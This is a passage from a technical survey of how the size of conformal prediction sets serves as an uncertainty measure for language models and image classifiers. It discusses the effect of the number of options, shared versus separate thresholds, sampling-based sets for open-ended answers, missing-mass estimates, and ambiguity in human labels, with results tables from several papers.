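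The last row avoids this problem by using the rate q introduced earlier, (average set size − coverage) / (K − 1). This rate is zero when the sets contain no wrong options, and for guessing it equals the coverage, whatever the number of options.

Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Monty Hall and Optimized Conformal Prediction to Improve Decision-Making with LLMs*, provide data for testing these measures. They extended four-option questions to 10 and 15 options, mostly by adding answers from other questions, and built LAC sets with a target coverage of 95%. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct cover exam questions (MMLU), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and the choice of a software function for a request (ToolAlpaca):

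| Task | Options | Accuracy | Average size | Share of options | log size / log K | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolAlpaca | 4 | 91% | 1.17 | 29% | 0.11 | 7% |
| ToolAlpaca | 10 | 85% | 1.51 | 15% | 0.18 | 6% |
| ToolAlpaca | 15 | 81% | 1.97 | 13% | 0.25 | 7% |
| MMLU | 4 | 64% | 2.56 | 64% | 0.68 | 53% |
| MMLU | 10 | 55% | 5.53 | 55% | 0.74 | 51% |
| MMLU | 15 | 52% | 7.69 | 51% | 0.75 | 48% |
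| TruthfulQA | 4 | 54% | 3.34 | 84% | 0.87 | 79% |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 39% | 7.06 | 71% | 0.85 | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 37% | 10.61 | 71% | 0.87 | 69% |

On MMLU, the share of options falls as the list grows, which suggests more certainty, but the ratio of logarithms rises, which suggests less. The rate q changes least on MMLU and ToolAlpaca, though it isn't stable for every model. For a version of Gemma-2, it rose on ToolAlpaca from 5% with four options to 18% with 15.

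No formula can fully remove the effect of the number of options, because a language model reads the options before it answers, so a longer list changes the task. When Vishwakarma and colleagues removed wrong options from TruthfulQA prediction sets and asked the models again, accuracy rose with the number of options removed.

Unequal coverage also matters more when there are many options. In their paper on Tilted Mondrian, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast their entropy-based lower limit, given earlier, rises with coverage. At 90% coverage, one more percentage point raises the limit by about 3.3% with four options and 9.1% with 1,000. Actual average set sizes can grow faster or slower than the limit.

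### Plausible and implausible wrong options

Implausible wrong options can make a normalised size misleading. If two of four options are absurd, a model can rule them out, guess between the other two, and reach 90% coverage with an average set size of 1.8. This is half the baseline of 3.6, so the model would look well informed.

The summarisation questions of Ye and colleagues, which include two unrelated summaries, are an example of this. Qwen-14B was right on 49% of these questions and 64% of the MMLU questions, but its LAC sets were slightly smaller on summarisation (2.26 options) than on MMLU (2.39). A model would get about 49% of the summarisation questions right by recognising which summaries belong to the article and then guessing between them.

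Changing the answer options can reverse which of two tasks has the larger average set size. Llama-2-7B had an accuracy of 45.6% on both MMLU and summarisation. With all six options, its average set size was 3.20 on MMLU and 3.30 on summarisation. Without "I don't know" and "None of the above", the average was 3.45 on MMLU and 2.93 on summarisation.

The MMLU sets grew even though the list became shorter. The likely reason is the unrandomised APS score, which contributes half of each published average. The lowest-ranked option always has an APS score of one. If the correct answer ranks last on more than 10% of the calibration questions, the threshold is also one, and every set contains all the options. With six options, the two that are never correct often rank last, which prevents this. On summarisation, the unrelated summaries can also rank last and prevent it, even in the shorter list.

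Falcon-7B, which scored at chance level, fits this explanation. Without the extra options, its sets averaged 3.76 or 3.77 on every task, close to 3.8, the midpoint between the sizes that guessing produces under APS (4) and LAC (3.6). A comparison with guessing should therefore use the size that guessing produces under the same score. The jump to full sets probably also exaggerates some of the gaps between weak and strong models in the earlier four-option figures.

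A model can do better than guessing even when its prediction sets contain a large share of the options. In an experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues on MMLU with 15 options, 42% of Gemma-2's sets contained all 15. The model's top answer was still right on 40% of those questions, six times the rate expected from guessing. The researchers also trained a small neural network to compute a better conformal score from the model's internal activity. On ToolAlpaca with 15 options, this score cut Gemma-2's average set size from 3.54 to 1.77 while keeping coverage above 95%. Half of the original size therefore came from how poorly the model's probabilities reflected the information in its internal activity.

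### LLaMA-13B on sixteen subjects

Comparing subjects within one benchmark keeps the number of options constant. Kumar and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B on 16 of the 57 MMLU subjects, each with at least 100 questions. The prompts told the model that it was the world's best expert in the subject, and GPT-4 wrote the sample questions. For each subject, half of the questions served to compute a separate LAC threshold and the other half to measure the sets:

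| Subject | Average size, 90% target | Average size, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Machine learning | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| College computer science | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Professional accounting | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Professional medicine | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Business ethics | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| College medicine | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Anatomy | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
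| High school computer science | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| High school biology | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Management | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Public relations | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Guessing without reading the question requires an average of 3.6 options per set for 90% coverage and 3.2 for 80%. The sets for formal logic and college chemistry were no smaller than this, and only those for marketing were much smaller.

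Kumar and colleagues grouped the subjects into business, medicine and computer science. Within each group, subjects with lower accuracy generally had larger sets. They show this in charts but give no correlation coefficient. The averages have error margins of up to 0.2, so the order of subjects in the middle of the table is uncertain.

Coverage also differed between subjects. At the 90% target, it was 91% for marketing, 93% for public relations, and 94% for management and computer security. Computer security averaged 2.2 options at 83% coverage and 2.9 at 94%, so at 91% it would average about 2.7. Its average would then be about 0.3 options above marketing's, instead of 0.5.

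Within each subject, accuracy also fell as the sets grew. Single-answer sets were right much more often than the model's top answers overall, and in most subjects even they had close to 90% coverage, unlike the LAC sets of InternLM-7B described earlier. However, a subject with 100 questions and an average set size of 3.6 has few single-answer sets, so its figures for them are imprecise.

### The mix of questions

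The average set size for a whole subject or benchmark depends on its mix of questions. Suppose a model's prediction sets average 1.4 options on recall questions and 3.4 on reasoning questions in exam A, and 1.2 and 3.2 in exam B. If recall questions make up 90% of exam A and 50% of exam B, the overall average is 1.6 for A and 2.2 for B, even though B has the smaller average for both kinds of question.

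Gao and colleagues found many reversals of this kind when they compared prediction sets for men and women. Their classifiers predicted people's occupations from US survey records for 2014 to 2018. At many combinations of education level and error rate, the gap in average set size between men and women with that education level had the opposite sign to the overall gap. Gao and colleagues then reweighted the two groups so that the classifier's outputs had the same distribution in both, without changing any prediction set. The number of reversals fell from 930 to 614, and the number of large ones from 400 to one.

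When two tasks contain the same kinds of questions, an evaluator can report the average set size for each kind or weight the kinds equally in both tasks. For example, Ye and colleagues weight four broad subject areas equally in their MMLU averages, which would change under a different weighting.

### Separate and shared thresholds

The subject averages above use a separate threshold for each subject, and applying one subject's threshold to another can change their order. With its own threshold, business ethics has larger sets than high school computer science (an average of 3.4 options against 3.2). With the threshold from high school computer science, coverage on business ethics was about 83%. Kumar and colleagues do not report the size of those sets, but business ethics averaged 2.8 options at the 80% target and 3.4 at the 90% target, so its average at 83% was probably about 3.0, which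 is below the 3.2 for high school computer science.

A single threshold computed from several tasks together has a similar effect. Suppose a model ranks the correct answer first on 82% of the questions, second on 13% and third on 5%, in both task A and task B. On every question in task A, it gives the four options probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. In task B, it gives them 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%. With α = 0.1 and equally many calibration questions from each task, the LAC sets are:

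| | Size, separate thresholds | Coverage, separate | Size, shared threshold | Coverage, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2 | 95% | 3 | 100% |
| Task B | 2 | 95% | 1 | 82% |

Both tasks use the same threshold, so their prediction sets include every option with a probability of at least 10%. Overall coverage is 91%, which meets the target, but coverage is too high on task A and too low on task B. The model appears three times as uncertain on task A when measured by average set size, although it ranks the correct answers equally well on both tasks.

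Ye and colleagues tried a shared threshold on the five tasks of their benchmark. The average set size rose for all 17 models they tested:

| Model | Size, separate | Size, shared | Coverage, separate | Coverage, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 1.93 | 2.18 | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-72B | 2.06 | 2.10 | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen-14B | 2.17 | 2.39 | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 2.15 | 2.29 | 92.2% | 91.8% |
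| Llama-2-70B | 2.16 | 2.23 | 93.1% | 93.0% |

Yi-34B has the smallest sets when each task has its own threshold, but Qwen-72B has the smallest when all tasks share one, at lower coverage. Ye and colleagues describe larger sets as showing higher uncertainty, yet the models gave the same probabilities in both analyses, and only the thresholds differed. The paper reports only overall coverage for the shared threshold, so it does not show which tasks had too much or too little coverage.

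Accurate probabilities would also produce the opposite of this increase, because separate thresholds could not then do better than LAC's single minimum probability. The increase suggests that answers given a probability of, say, 20% are correct more often in some tasks than in others. Including APS and filling empty sets may also contribute to the increase.

Separate thresholds with matched coverage are therefore better for comparing tasks. A shared threshold suits a system that receives mixed questions without knowing which task they belong to. The resulting set sizes are those users will receive, but they need to be reported with each task's coverage.

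### Set size as a monitoring signal

After deployment, operators often lack the correct answers and so cannot measure accuracy or coverage. They can still compute average set size without labels and, with the threshold fixed, watch for changes. A rise may mean that the questions have become harder or come from an unfamiliar subject. It can also result from a longer list of options, a new prompt, a different mix of subjects, or a model update that spreads probability more evenly across the options.

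Coverage may have fallen by the time average set size rises, because larger sets may compensate only partly for the change in the questions. Coverage can also fail without any rise in average set size. If a model gives 95% probability to one option on a new type of question but is right only 60% of the time, it returns single-answer sets with 60% coverage. If a change in the law makes old answers wrong while the questions stay the same, the sets do not change. The average can fall as uncertainty grows if more LAC sets are empty, so the operator should track empty sets separately.

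Recomputing the threshold without labels does not solve the problem. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines a method that treats the model's own top answers as correct. At a target of 80%, the average set size stayed at about 0.80 across 41 degrees of shift, because the method is designed to keep it there. Yet the share of misclassified inputs whose sets contained the wrong top answer ranged from 11% to 77%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves more generally that, if the data can change in any way, no rule that uses no labels can always recover the correct threshold for every class.

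A change in average set size is therefore a reason to label some new examples. With 200 randomly chosen questions, the standard error of coverage is about two percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 90% to 83% in most cases. The labelled examples can also help to correct the sets. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) develops methods that use labelled data from the new setting. In tests on a mixture of ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the methods reached the 90% coverage target and produced larger sets for images on which the classifier was less reliable.

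## Set size for open-ended answers

A program can score every option in a multiple-choice question, but it can't score every possible answer to an open-ended question such as "In which city is the Statue of Liberty?" A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments could produce about 3 × 10²² different answers that are five fragments long. Researchers therefore have the model answer the question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and build the prediction set from these samples.

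Coverage also needs a new definition, because many texts can be correct. Evaluators use a check that accepts or rejects each answer, for example by comparing it with a recorded answer or by running a generated program on test cases. A set covers a question if it contains at least one answer that passes the check.

### Conformal language modelling

Several later papers use as their baseline a method that Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Conformal Language Modeling*. It builds the set for a question one sample at a time:

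1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its probability, adjusted for length, is below a first threshold, or if its wording overlaps with an answer already in the set by more than a second threshold. Then return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, add the answer to the set and compute a confidence for the whole set, such as the highest probability of any answer in it.
4. Stop if this confidence reaches a third threshold. Otherwise return to step 1, up to a maximum number of samples, which was 20 in the experiments.

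The number of samples should depend on how likely each one is to be correct. In a simplified case where each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k samples are all wrong is (1 − p)^k. Getting this below 10% takes four samples when p is 0.5 and 11 when p is 0.2. In practice p is unknown, so the method has to learn from labelled examples when to stop.

Quach and colleagues try many combinations of the three thresholds on the calibration questions and count the misses for each, because with three thresholds there is no single list of scores to sort. A combination passes if so few misses would be unlikely were its true miss rate equal to the allowed rate. Suppose the user allows 10% misses and there are 100 calibration questions. At a true miss rate of 10%, four or fewer misses would occur 2.4% of the time and five or fewer 5.8% of the time, so at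 a 5% significance level a combination with four misses passes and one with five fails. Trying many combinations requires a further correction.

This guarantee is stricter than the usual one because the selected thresholds keep the miss rate within the limit with 95% probability over the choice of calibration questions. With few calibration questions, this can require coverage well above the target and therefore larger sets. If no combination of thresholds passes, the method returns none.

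Quach and colleagues choose the passing combination with the lowest weighted sum of the average set size and the share of samples taken after the first correct answer. The evaluator sets the weights, so the average set size depends partly on how much weight they give to avoiding extra samples. It also depends on how the method computes confidence. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, LLaMA-13B's sets were more than twice as large when confidence was the number of samples as when it was based on the probabilities of the answers.

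### Sets built without probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, and the method of Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, needs nothing else. One could estimate an answer's probability by counting how often it appears, but an error margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence can take 9,604 samples. With 30 samples the margin can be 18 points. Su and colleagues argue that conformal prediction depends on the order of the scores and not on their exact values, so rough frequencies may be enough. Many answers have the same frequency, however, so they add two terms to separate them:

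score = −(share of samples with this answer) + λ₁ · (entropy of the samples) − λ₂ · (similarity to the most frequent answer).

The entropy term is the same for all answers to a question and is high when the samples disagree. The similarity term distinguishes between equally frequent answers to the same question and is not applied to the most frequent answer. The rest of the method is ordinary split conformal prediction, except that a calibration question gets an infinite score if none of its samples is correct.

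The entropy term raises every score on questions where the samples disagree, which makes it harder for any answer to enter the set. At a fixed threshold, the term can therefore shrink the sets for the questions the model is least certain about.

With Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, the method produced sets of 2.19 answers on average at 80.1% coverage, against 2.29 at 80.2% for conformal language modelling. On WebQuestions, a collection of questions people asked a search engine, the coverage target was lower and the method produced larger sets than conformal language modelling, averaging 5.33 answers at 65.1% coverage against 4.54 at 65.3%. Some averages were below one. At 55.2% coverage on TriviaQA, the average was 0.66, so at least 34% of the sets were empty.

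Ye and colleagues tested how well sampled frequencies can replace probabilities by building prediction sets for Qwen-72B on MMLU both ways. Sets based on 50 samples per question averaged 2.43 options at 90.5% coverage, and sets based on the model's probabilities averaged 2.33 at 93.3%. They consider the approximation good, and the two distributions were similar. But the sampled sets were larger despite covering less, so the gap at matched coverage would be wider than 0.10 options. Each question also had only six options, whereas free-text samples can spread over many more answers.

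### Merging answers by meaning

Suppose a model answers the question about the Statue of Liberty ten times:

| Answer | Times sampled |
|---|---|
| New York City | 3 |
| New York | 2 |
| NYC | 1 |
| New York, NY | 1 |
| Philadelphia | 2 |
| Boston | 1 |

A set containing all the sampled answers has size 6 when counted by wording and size 3 when counted by meaning. Merging the four wordings for New York lowers the entropy from 2.4 to 1.2 bits. Without merging, a model that varies its phrasing looks less certain than one that always uses the same wording, even if both are equally sure about the city.

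Merging also affects which answers enter the prediction set, as with the options "car" and "automobile" earlier. If an answer needs at least 40% of the samples, New York enters only after merging, when it has 70%. The threshold changes too, because merging changes the scores of the calibration questions.

Simple text rules catch only some paraphrases. Removing capitals, articles and punctuation does not turn "NYC" into "New York City", and comparing shared words does not match them either. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups two answers together when a language-inference model classifies each as implying the other. Azizi converts answers into vectors and adds an answer to a cluster when it lies close to the cluster's first answer, so the grouping can depend on the order in which the model generated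 the answers.

A merging rule that is too strict counts paraphrases as separate answers and enlarges the set. One that is too loose might merge "1912" and "1913", which shrinks the set and can count a wrong answer as correct. An evaluator should therefore use the same rule for all models and check a sample of its decisions by hand. Even with a perfect rule, a set can be large because the question has several correct answers that differ in meaning.

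### When the correct answer is never sampled

The number of samples limits the size of the set. With 20 samples, a question on which the model would eventually give 200 different answers cannot get a set larger than 20. More seriously, as noted earlier, even the largest set misses when all the samples are wrong. Overall coverage is therefore

coverage = (share of questions with a correct sample) × (coverage among those questions).

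The first factor is the upper limit on coverage. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, found that GPT-4o-mini produced a correct answer within 25 samples on about 85% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Sets built from these samples therefore cannot reach 90% coverage.

Li and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error rate by counting the calibration questions for which no sampled answer is correct and dividing by n + 1. With 14 such questions among 99, the estimate is 14%. Their threshold rule also counts the new question as a possible miss, so α must be at least 15%.

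When α is below the lowest achievable error rate, set size can stop changing with α. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *COPU*, ran the method of Su and colleagues with Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA. As they raised the target coverage from 68% to 75%, actual coverage stayed between 64.0% and 64.9%, and average set size between 3.11 and 3.17. The threshold had probably become infinite, so every set already contained all the distinct samples. If so, the average set size is just the average number of different answers the model gave per question.

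The same limit makes a free-text experiment by Ye and colleagues hard to interpret. They sampled 20 answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions and accepted an answer only if it exactly matched a recorded one. The conformal score was perplexity, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability per word fragment. The target coverage was 90%:

| Model | Accuracy | Average size | Coverage |
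|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 76.5% | 2.63 | 88.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.8% | 2.40 | 83.9% |
| Qwen-14B | 66.6% | 3.83 | 82.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 64.9% | 3.06 | 78.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 59.4% | 5.02 | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57.5% | 6.12 | 78.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 55.7% | 6.27 | 76.5% |

No model reached the target coverage, and coverage differed by up to 12 percentage points between models, so comparing these sizes does not show which models are more uncertain. For example, Llama-2-13B has smaller sets than Qwen-72B, but they contain the correct answer less often.

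Falcon-7B has larger sets than Qwen-72B and lower coverage, so it is clearly worse at producing the recorded answers. But the difference of 3.64 answers does not measure how much less certain it is. Exact matching does not merge paraphrases, so part of the difference may come from wording. Falcon-7B may also be unable to match Qwen-72B's coverage of 88.9% with 20 samples at any threshold. If the thresholds were based only on questions with a correct sample, the formula above would imply that Falcon-7B produced a correct answer for only about 85% of the questions, compared with about 99% for Qwen-72B.

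One response is to predict from the question alone whether the samples will include a correct answer. Azizi trains a classifier to do this and computes the threshold only from the questions the classifier selects. If a share ρ of those questions has no correct sample, coverage on them lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, mean coverage was 65% on all questions and 74% on the selected ones, many of which still had no correct sample.

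### Estimating the probability of unseen answers

Another approach lets the set include an option that stands for every answer the model has not yet given. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) calls this option "everything else". A set that includes it always counts as containing the correct answer, so any coverage target can be met. But such a set tells the user little, so the aim is to include the option as rarely as possible.

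To decide when to include it, the method estimates the missing mass, the total probability of the answers that have not yet appeared. It uses the Good–Turing estimate:

estimated missing mass = (number of answers seen exactly once) / (number of samples).

If many answers have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. In the ten-sample example, only Boston appears once when answers are grouped by meaning, so the estimate is 10%. If they are grouped by wording, "NYC" and "New York, NY" also appear once, and the estimate rises to 30%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes the same inflation when paraphrases are counted separately.

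An answer that has appeared gets a score of one minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" gets two minus the missing mass. "Everything else" therefore has the highest score and is the last option to enter the prediction set for any question. Across questions, it enters first where the missing mass is largest. Sampling stops when the expected reduction in missing mass from one more sample is too small to justify taking it. A related formula estimates this reduction as twice the number of answers seen exactly twice, divided by the square of the number of samples. In the example, only Philadelphia appears exactly twice when answers are grouped by meaning, so the estimated reduction is 2 × 1/100, or two percentage points.

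Noorani and colleagues compared their method with conformal language modelling and a variant named SCOPE-Gen, using the same average number of samples. They added "everything else" to the two older methods, which were not designed for it. The tasks were naming geometric shapes, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and reasoning about dates:

| Task and target | Method | Coverage | Sets with "everything else" | Covered without it |
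|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 60% | Conformal language modelling | 58% | 40% | 18% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 68% | 38% | 30% |
| | Missing mass | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| GSM8K, 95% | Conformal language modelling | 93% | 70% | 23% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 93% | 61% | 32% |
| | Missing mass | 95% | 16% | 79% |
| Dates, 70% | Conformal language modelling | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 78% | 51% | 27% |
| | Missing mass | 71% | 25% | 46% |

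The last column, the third minus the fourth, gives the share of questions for which the set included a correct answer without relying on "everything else". The missing-mass method did best on this measure in all three tasks, although each task had only 250 or 300 questions and the 16% on GSM8K varied by about 14 points between random splits.

Average set size is especially misleading for open-ended answers because it counts only the named answers. Once a set includes "everything else", naming other answers adds nothing to coverage, so the method leaves them out. The questions the model is most uncertain about can therefore have the smallest sets. Reports that give the average should also give the share of sets that include "everything else".

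The missing mass depends on the model's answers, not on which answer is correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, no answer appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Calibration still maintains average coverage, because frequent errors like this raise the threshold until more sets include "everything else".

Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the estimate's error. With 20 samples, the bound at 95% confidence is larger than 1, so it is uninformative. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,600 samples. Typical errors are smaller than this worst-case bound, but a single question's estimate from 20 samples is still unreliable.

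### Results across models

Wang and colleagues avoid the limit on coverage in a different way. They sample five answers per question and add the recorded answer if it is missing. They then compute the probability of each candidate and apply the LAC score. At a target of 90%, the average sizes, with coverage in brackets, were:

| Model | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | SQuAD | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
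| Llama-2-7B | 2.48 (89.8%) | 2.87 (90.4%) | 2.00 (88.4%) | 4.70 (92.1%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.98 (90.3%) | 2.72 (90.3%) | 1.47 (88.2%) | 4.19 (87.1%) |
| Mistral-7B | 1.02 (89.8%) | 1.26 (91.1%) | 1.11 (89.3%) | 1.88 (88.3%) |
| Falcon-7B | 1.02 (90.0%) | 1.26 (91.8%) | 1.12 (90.7%) | 1.88 (92.3%) |
| MPT-7B | 1.45 (90.4%) | 1.64 (90.8%) | 1.36 (89.7%) | 0.97 (96.9%) |
| Yi-6B | 1.04 (89.5%) | 1.25 (91.6%) | 1.00 (91.9%) | 1.64 (88.3%) |

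Coverage is much more even than in the earlier TriviaQA experiment, but only because the evaluators supplied the correct answers, which is impossible when the answer is unknown. Falcon-7B's average set size on TriviaQA is 1.02 here, compared with 6.27 in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. If no set is empty, an average of 1.02 at 90% coverage requires the top candidate to be correct at least 88% of the time, but Falcon-7B's accuracy in the earlier experiment was 56%.

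The added answer therefore seems to have made the task much easier. This may be because the score multiplies the probabilities of all the word fragments in an answer, which favours short recorded answers over longer sampled ones. Wang and colleagues interpret the small sets as confidence, but they may mostly reflect how easy it is to distinguish the recorded answer from five sampled ones.

Shahrokhi and colleagues train a small model to predict how many samples a question will need, adjust the prediction with conformal methods, and abstain when the number exceeds the sampling budget. They do not supply the correct answer. They compared Phi-2, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K and a set of short programming tasks. Models that solved more problems generally had smaller sets. This pattern was less regular at error rates of 15% and 20%, where Phi-2 abstained more often than Llama 3 8B, which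 reduced its average set size. Overall coverage met the target, but an abstention counts as covering the question, just as "everything else" does.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 papers published up to early 2026. They expected methods without access to probabilities to produce larger sets, but those methods produced smaller sets with coverage closer to the target, especially for open-ended answers. The methods were tested on different models, datasets and error rates, so the results do not establish that sampled answers measure uncertainty better than probabilities do.

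To compare models directly on free text, an evaluator can draw the same number of samples from each model and merge the answers by the same rule. The model with a correct sample for the smallest share of questions then limits the coverage at which all the models can be compared. If that share is 80%, the evaluator can compare average set sizes at 75% coverage, for example, and separately report each model's share of questions without a correct sample.

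## Large sets caused by ambiguous answers

A model can have the same average set size on two tests for different reasons. In test A, 60% of the questions have one clear answer. The other 40% have two equally defensible answers, and the answer key records one of them at random. The model's probabilities reflect this, with 100% on each clear answer and 50% on each answer in a defensible pair. In test B, every question has one correct answer, but on 40% of them the model gives 50% to the correct answer and 50% to a wrong one.

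| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Average LAC set size at α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Highest accuracy any model can expect | 80% | 100% |
| Smallest average size at full coverage | 1.4 | 1.0 |

A better model could answer every question in test B correctly and would then need only one option per set, but no model can do better on test A, because the answer marked correct is picked at random from two defensible ones. The model's probabilities and errors follow the same pattern in both tests, so an evaluator with only these data cannot tell the tests apart.

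### The entropy floor

The entropy-based limit given earlier puts a floor under the average set size:

average set size ≥ exp(H(Y|X) − h(α) − α ln(K − 1)),

where H(Y|X) is the entropy of the recorded answer given the question and h(α) that of an event with probability α.

Gao and colleagues prove it by considering what someone who sees the question and the set still has to learn. That person first has to learn whether the set contains the recorded answer, which accounts for at most h(α) of the entropy. If it does, they have to learn which option in the set is the recorded answer, which accounts for at most the logarithm of the set's size. If it doesn't, up to K − 1 other options remain, but the probability of this is at most α. Gao and colleagues credit the argument to a 2024 paper by Correia, Massoli and colleagues.

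The floor can be far below the true minimum. Suppose every question has four options, two of which are equally defensible. At α = 0.1, the floor is exp(0.693 − 0.325 − 0.110), or 1.29. But each defensible option adds only 50% coverage, so 90% coverage requires an average of 1.8 options. The smallest sets contain both defensible answers on 80% of the questions and one on the other 20%. It is uncertain whether the set contains the recorded answer only on that 20%. This uncertainty accounts for 0.139 of the entropy, but the formula subtracts 0.325 for it. The formula also subtracts 0.110 for uncertainty about which answer a set has missed, although only one defensible answer is left in that case.

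The floor is uninformative for test A. The entropy is 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277, less than h(0.1), so the exponent is negative and the floor is one. The true minimum at 90% coverage is 1.2.

Turned around, the same inequality limits how ambiguous a test can be:

H(Y|X) ≤ ln(average set size) + h(α) + α ln(K − 1).

With four options, 90% coverage and an average set size of 1.1, the entropy of the answer is at most 0.53 nats, compared with 1.39 for four equally likely answers. A small average therefore rules out extreme ambiguity, but a large one does not show that the questions are ambiguous, because an inaccurate model also produces large sets on questions with a single answer.

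Set size is more closely linked to ambiguity for single inputs, but only if the probabilities are correct. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) considers the smallest sets that the true probabilities allow. If one input needs a larger set than another at every error rate, its true probabilities are more spread out. For any number k, the total probability of its k most probable answers is no higher than that of the other input's k most probable answers. Real models only estimate these probabilities, and evaluators usually report results at one error rate.

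### What set size captures

Some researchers interpret set size mainly as a measure of ambiguity. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* argues that conformal scores come from a single set of softmax probabilities, which cannot represent ignorance. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* likewise notes that conformal prediction usually relies on classifiers that can represent ambiguity but not ignorance.

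The benchmarks described earlier instead treat set size as a measure of the model's uncertainty. This is partly justified when several models answer the same questions at the same coverage. The questions are equally ambiguous for all of them, so differences in size must come from the models or from how the evaluator builds the sets. It is not justified when the evaluator compares tasks, because one task may have more questions with several defensible answers.

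The argument from softmax probabilities shows only that a model cannot indicate when its uncertainty comes from ignorance. Ignorance can still enlarge the sets, as it does in test B. According to the radio-galaxy paper, flaws in how a model generalises also enlarge the sets, and the method cannot separate their effect from that of ambiguity. Set size is therefore best understood as reflecting both causes, to the extent that they show up in the model's probabilities. Calling it a measure of "total uncertainty" would be too strong, because a model that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input can return a single answer.

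Zargarbashi and colleagues find that ignorance is linked to the difference in set size between split conformal prediction and full conformal prediction, which retrains the model with each candidate answer in turn.

Zhang and Bates study how much prediction sets shrink when a model receives extra information, and their theory does not require settling the dispute. They prove that, apart from the effects of model errors and the limited calibration sample, processing a piece of information cannot increase the reduction it produces. In this important respect, the reduction behaves like a measure of information. The information it measures is about the recorded answer, so a relevant textbook passage would shrink the sets in test B, but in test A only a clue about which answer the key happened to record would do so.

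### Set size and human disagreement

Hagos and Lundström tested directly whether large prediction sets reflect ambiguity, in a March 2026 paper at the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision. They used four image datasets in which several people had labelled each test image, and counted the distinct labels each image received. CIFAR-10H has about 50 votes for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. MLRSNet has satellite images in 46 categories. FER+ has images of faces, sorted into seven expressions, with about nine votes per image. For ImageNet-ReaL, five people judged which of eight candidate labels applied to each photograph.

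The researchers trained eight neural networks from scratch and built LAC, APS and RAPS sets. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between set size and the number of human labels. It is 1 if both rank the images identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They also correlated set size with the entropy of the model's softmax probabilities. The ranges across the eight networks were:

| Dataset | Images with two or more labels | Average size, LAC | Human labels, LAC | Human labels, APS | Softmax entropy, LAC | Softmax entropy, APS |
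|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 56% | 1.04 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| MLRSNet | 97% | 1.34 | −0.01 to 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.06 | 0.25 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| FER+ | 70% | 1.53 | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 16% | 2.24 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.95 |

RAPS gave similar results to APS. Only two of the 96 correlations between set size and the number of human labels reached 0.4. Correlations with the entropy of the human votes, which could be computed for CIFAR-10H and FER+, were also mostly weak. Poor probability calibration is unlikely to explain these results, since the median calibration error was only 2.4%. Hagos and Lundström conclude that one should not uncritically use set size as a measure of ambiguity.

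Set size unsurprisingly correlates strongly with softmax entropy, because both are computed from the same probabilities. The correlations suggest that the sets mostly follow the model's probabilities, and that these probabilities do not match the human labels. But part of the mismatch comes from how the study measures ambiguity.

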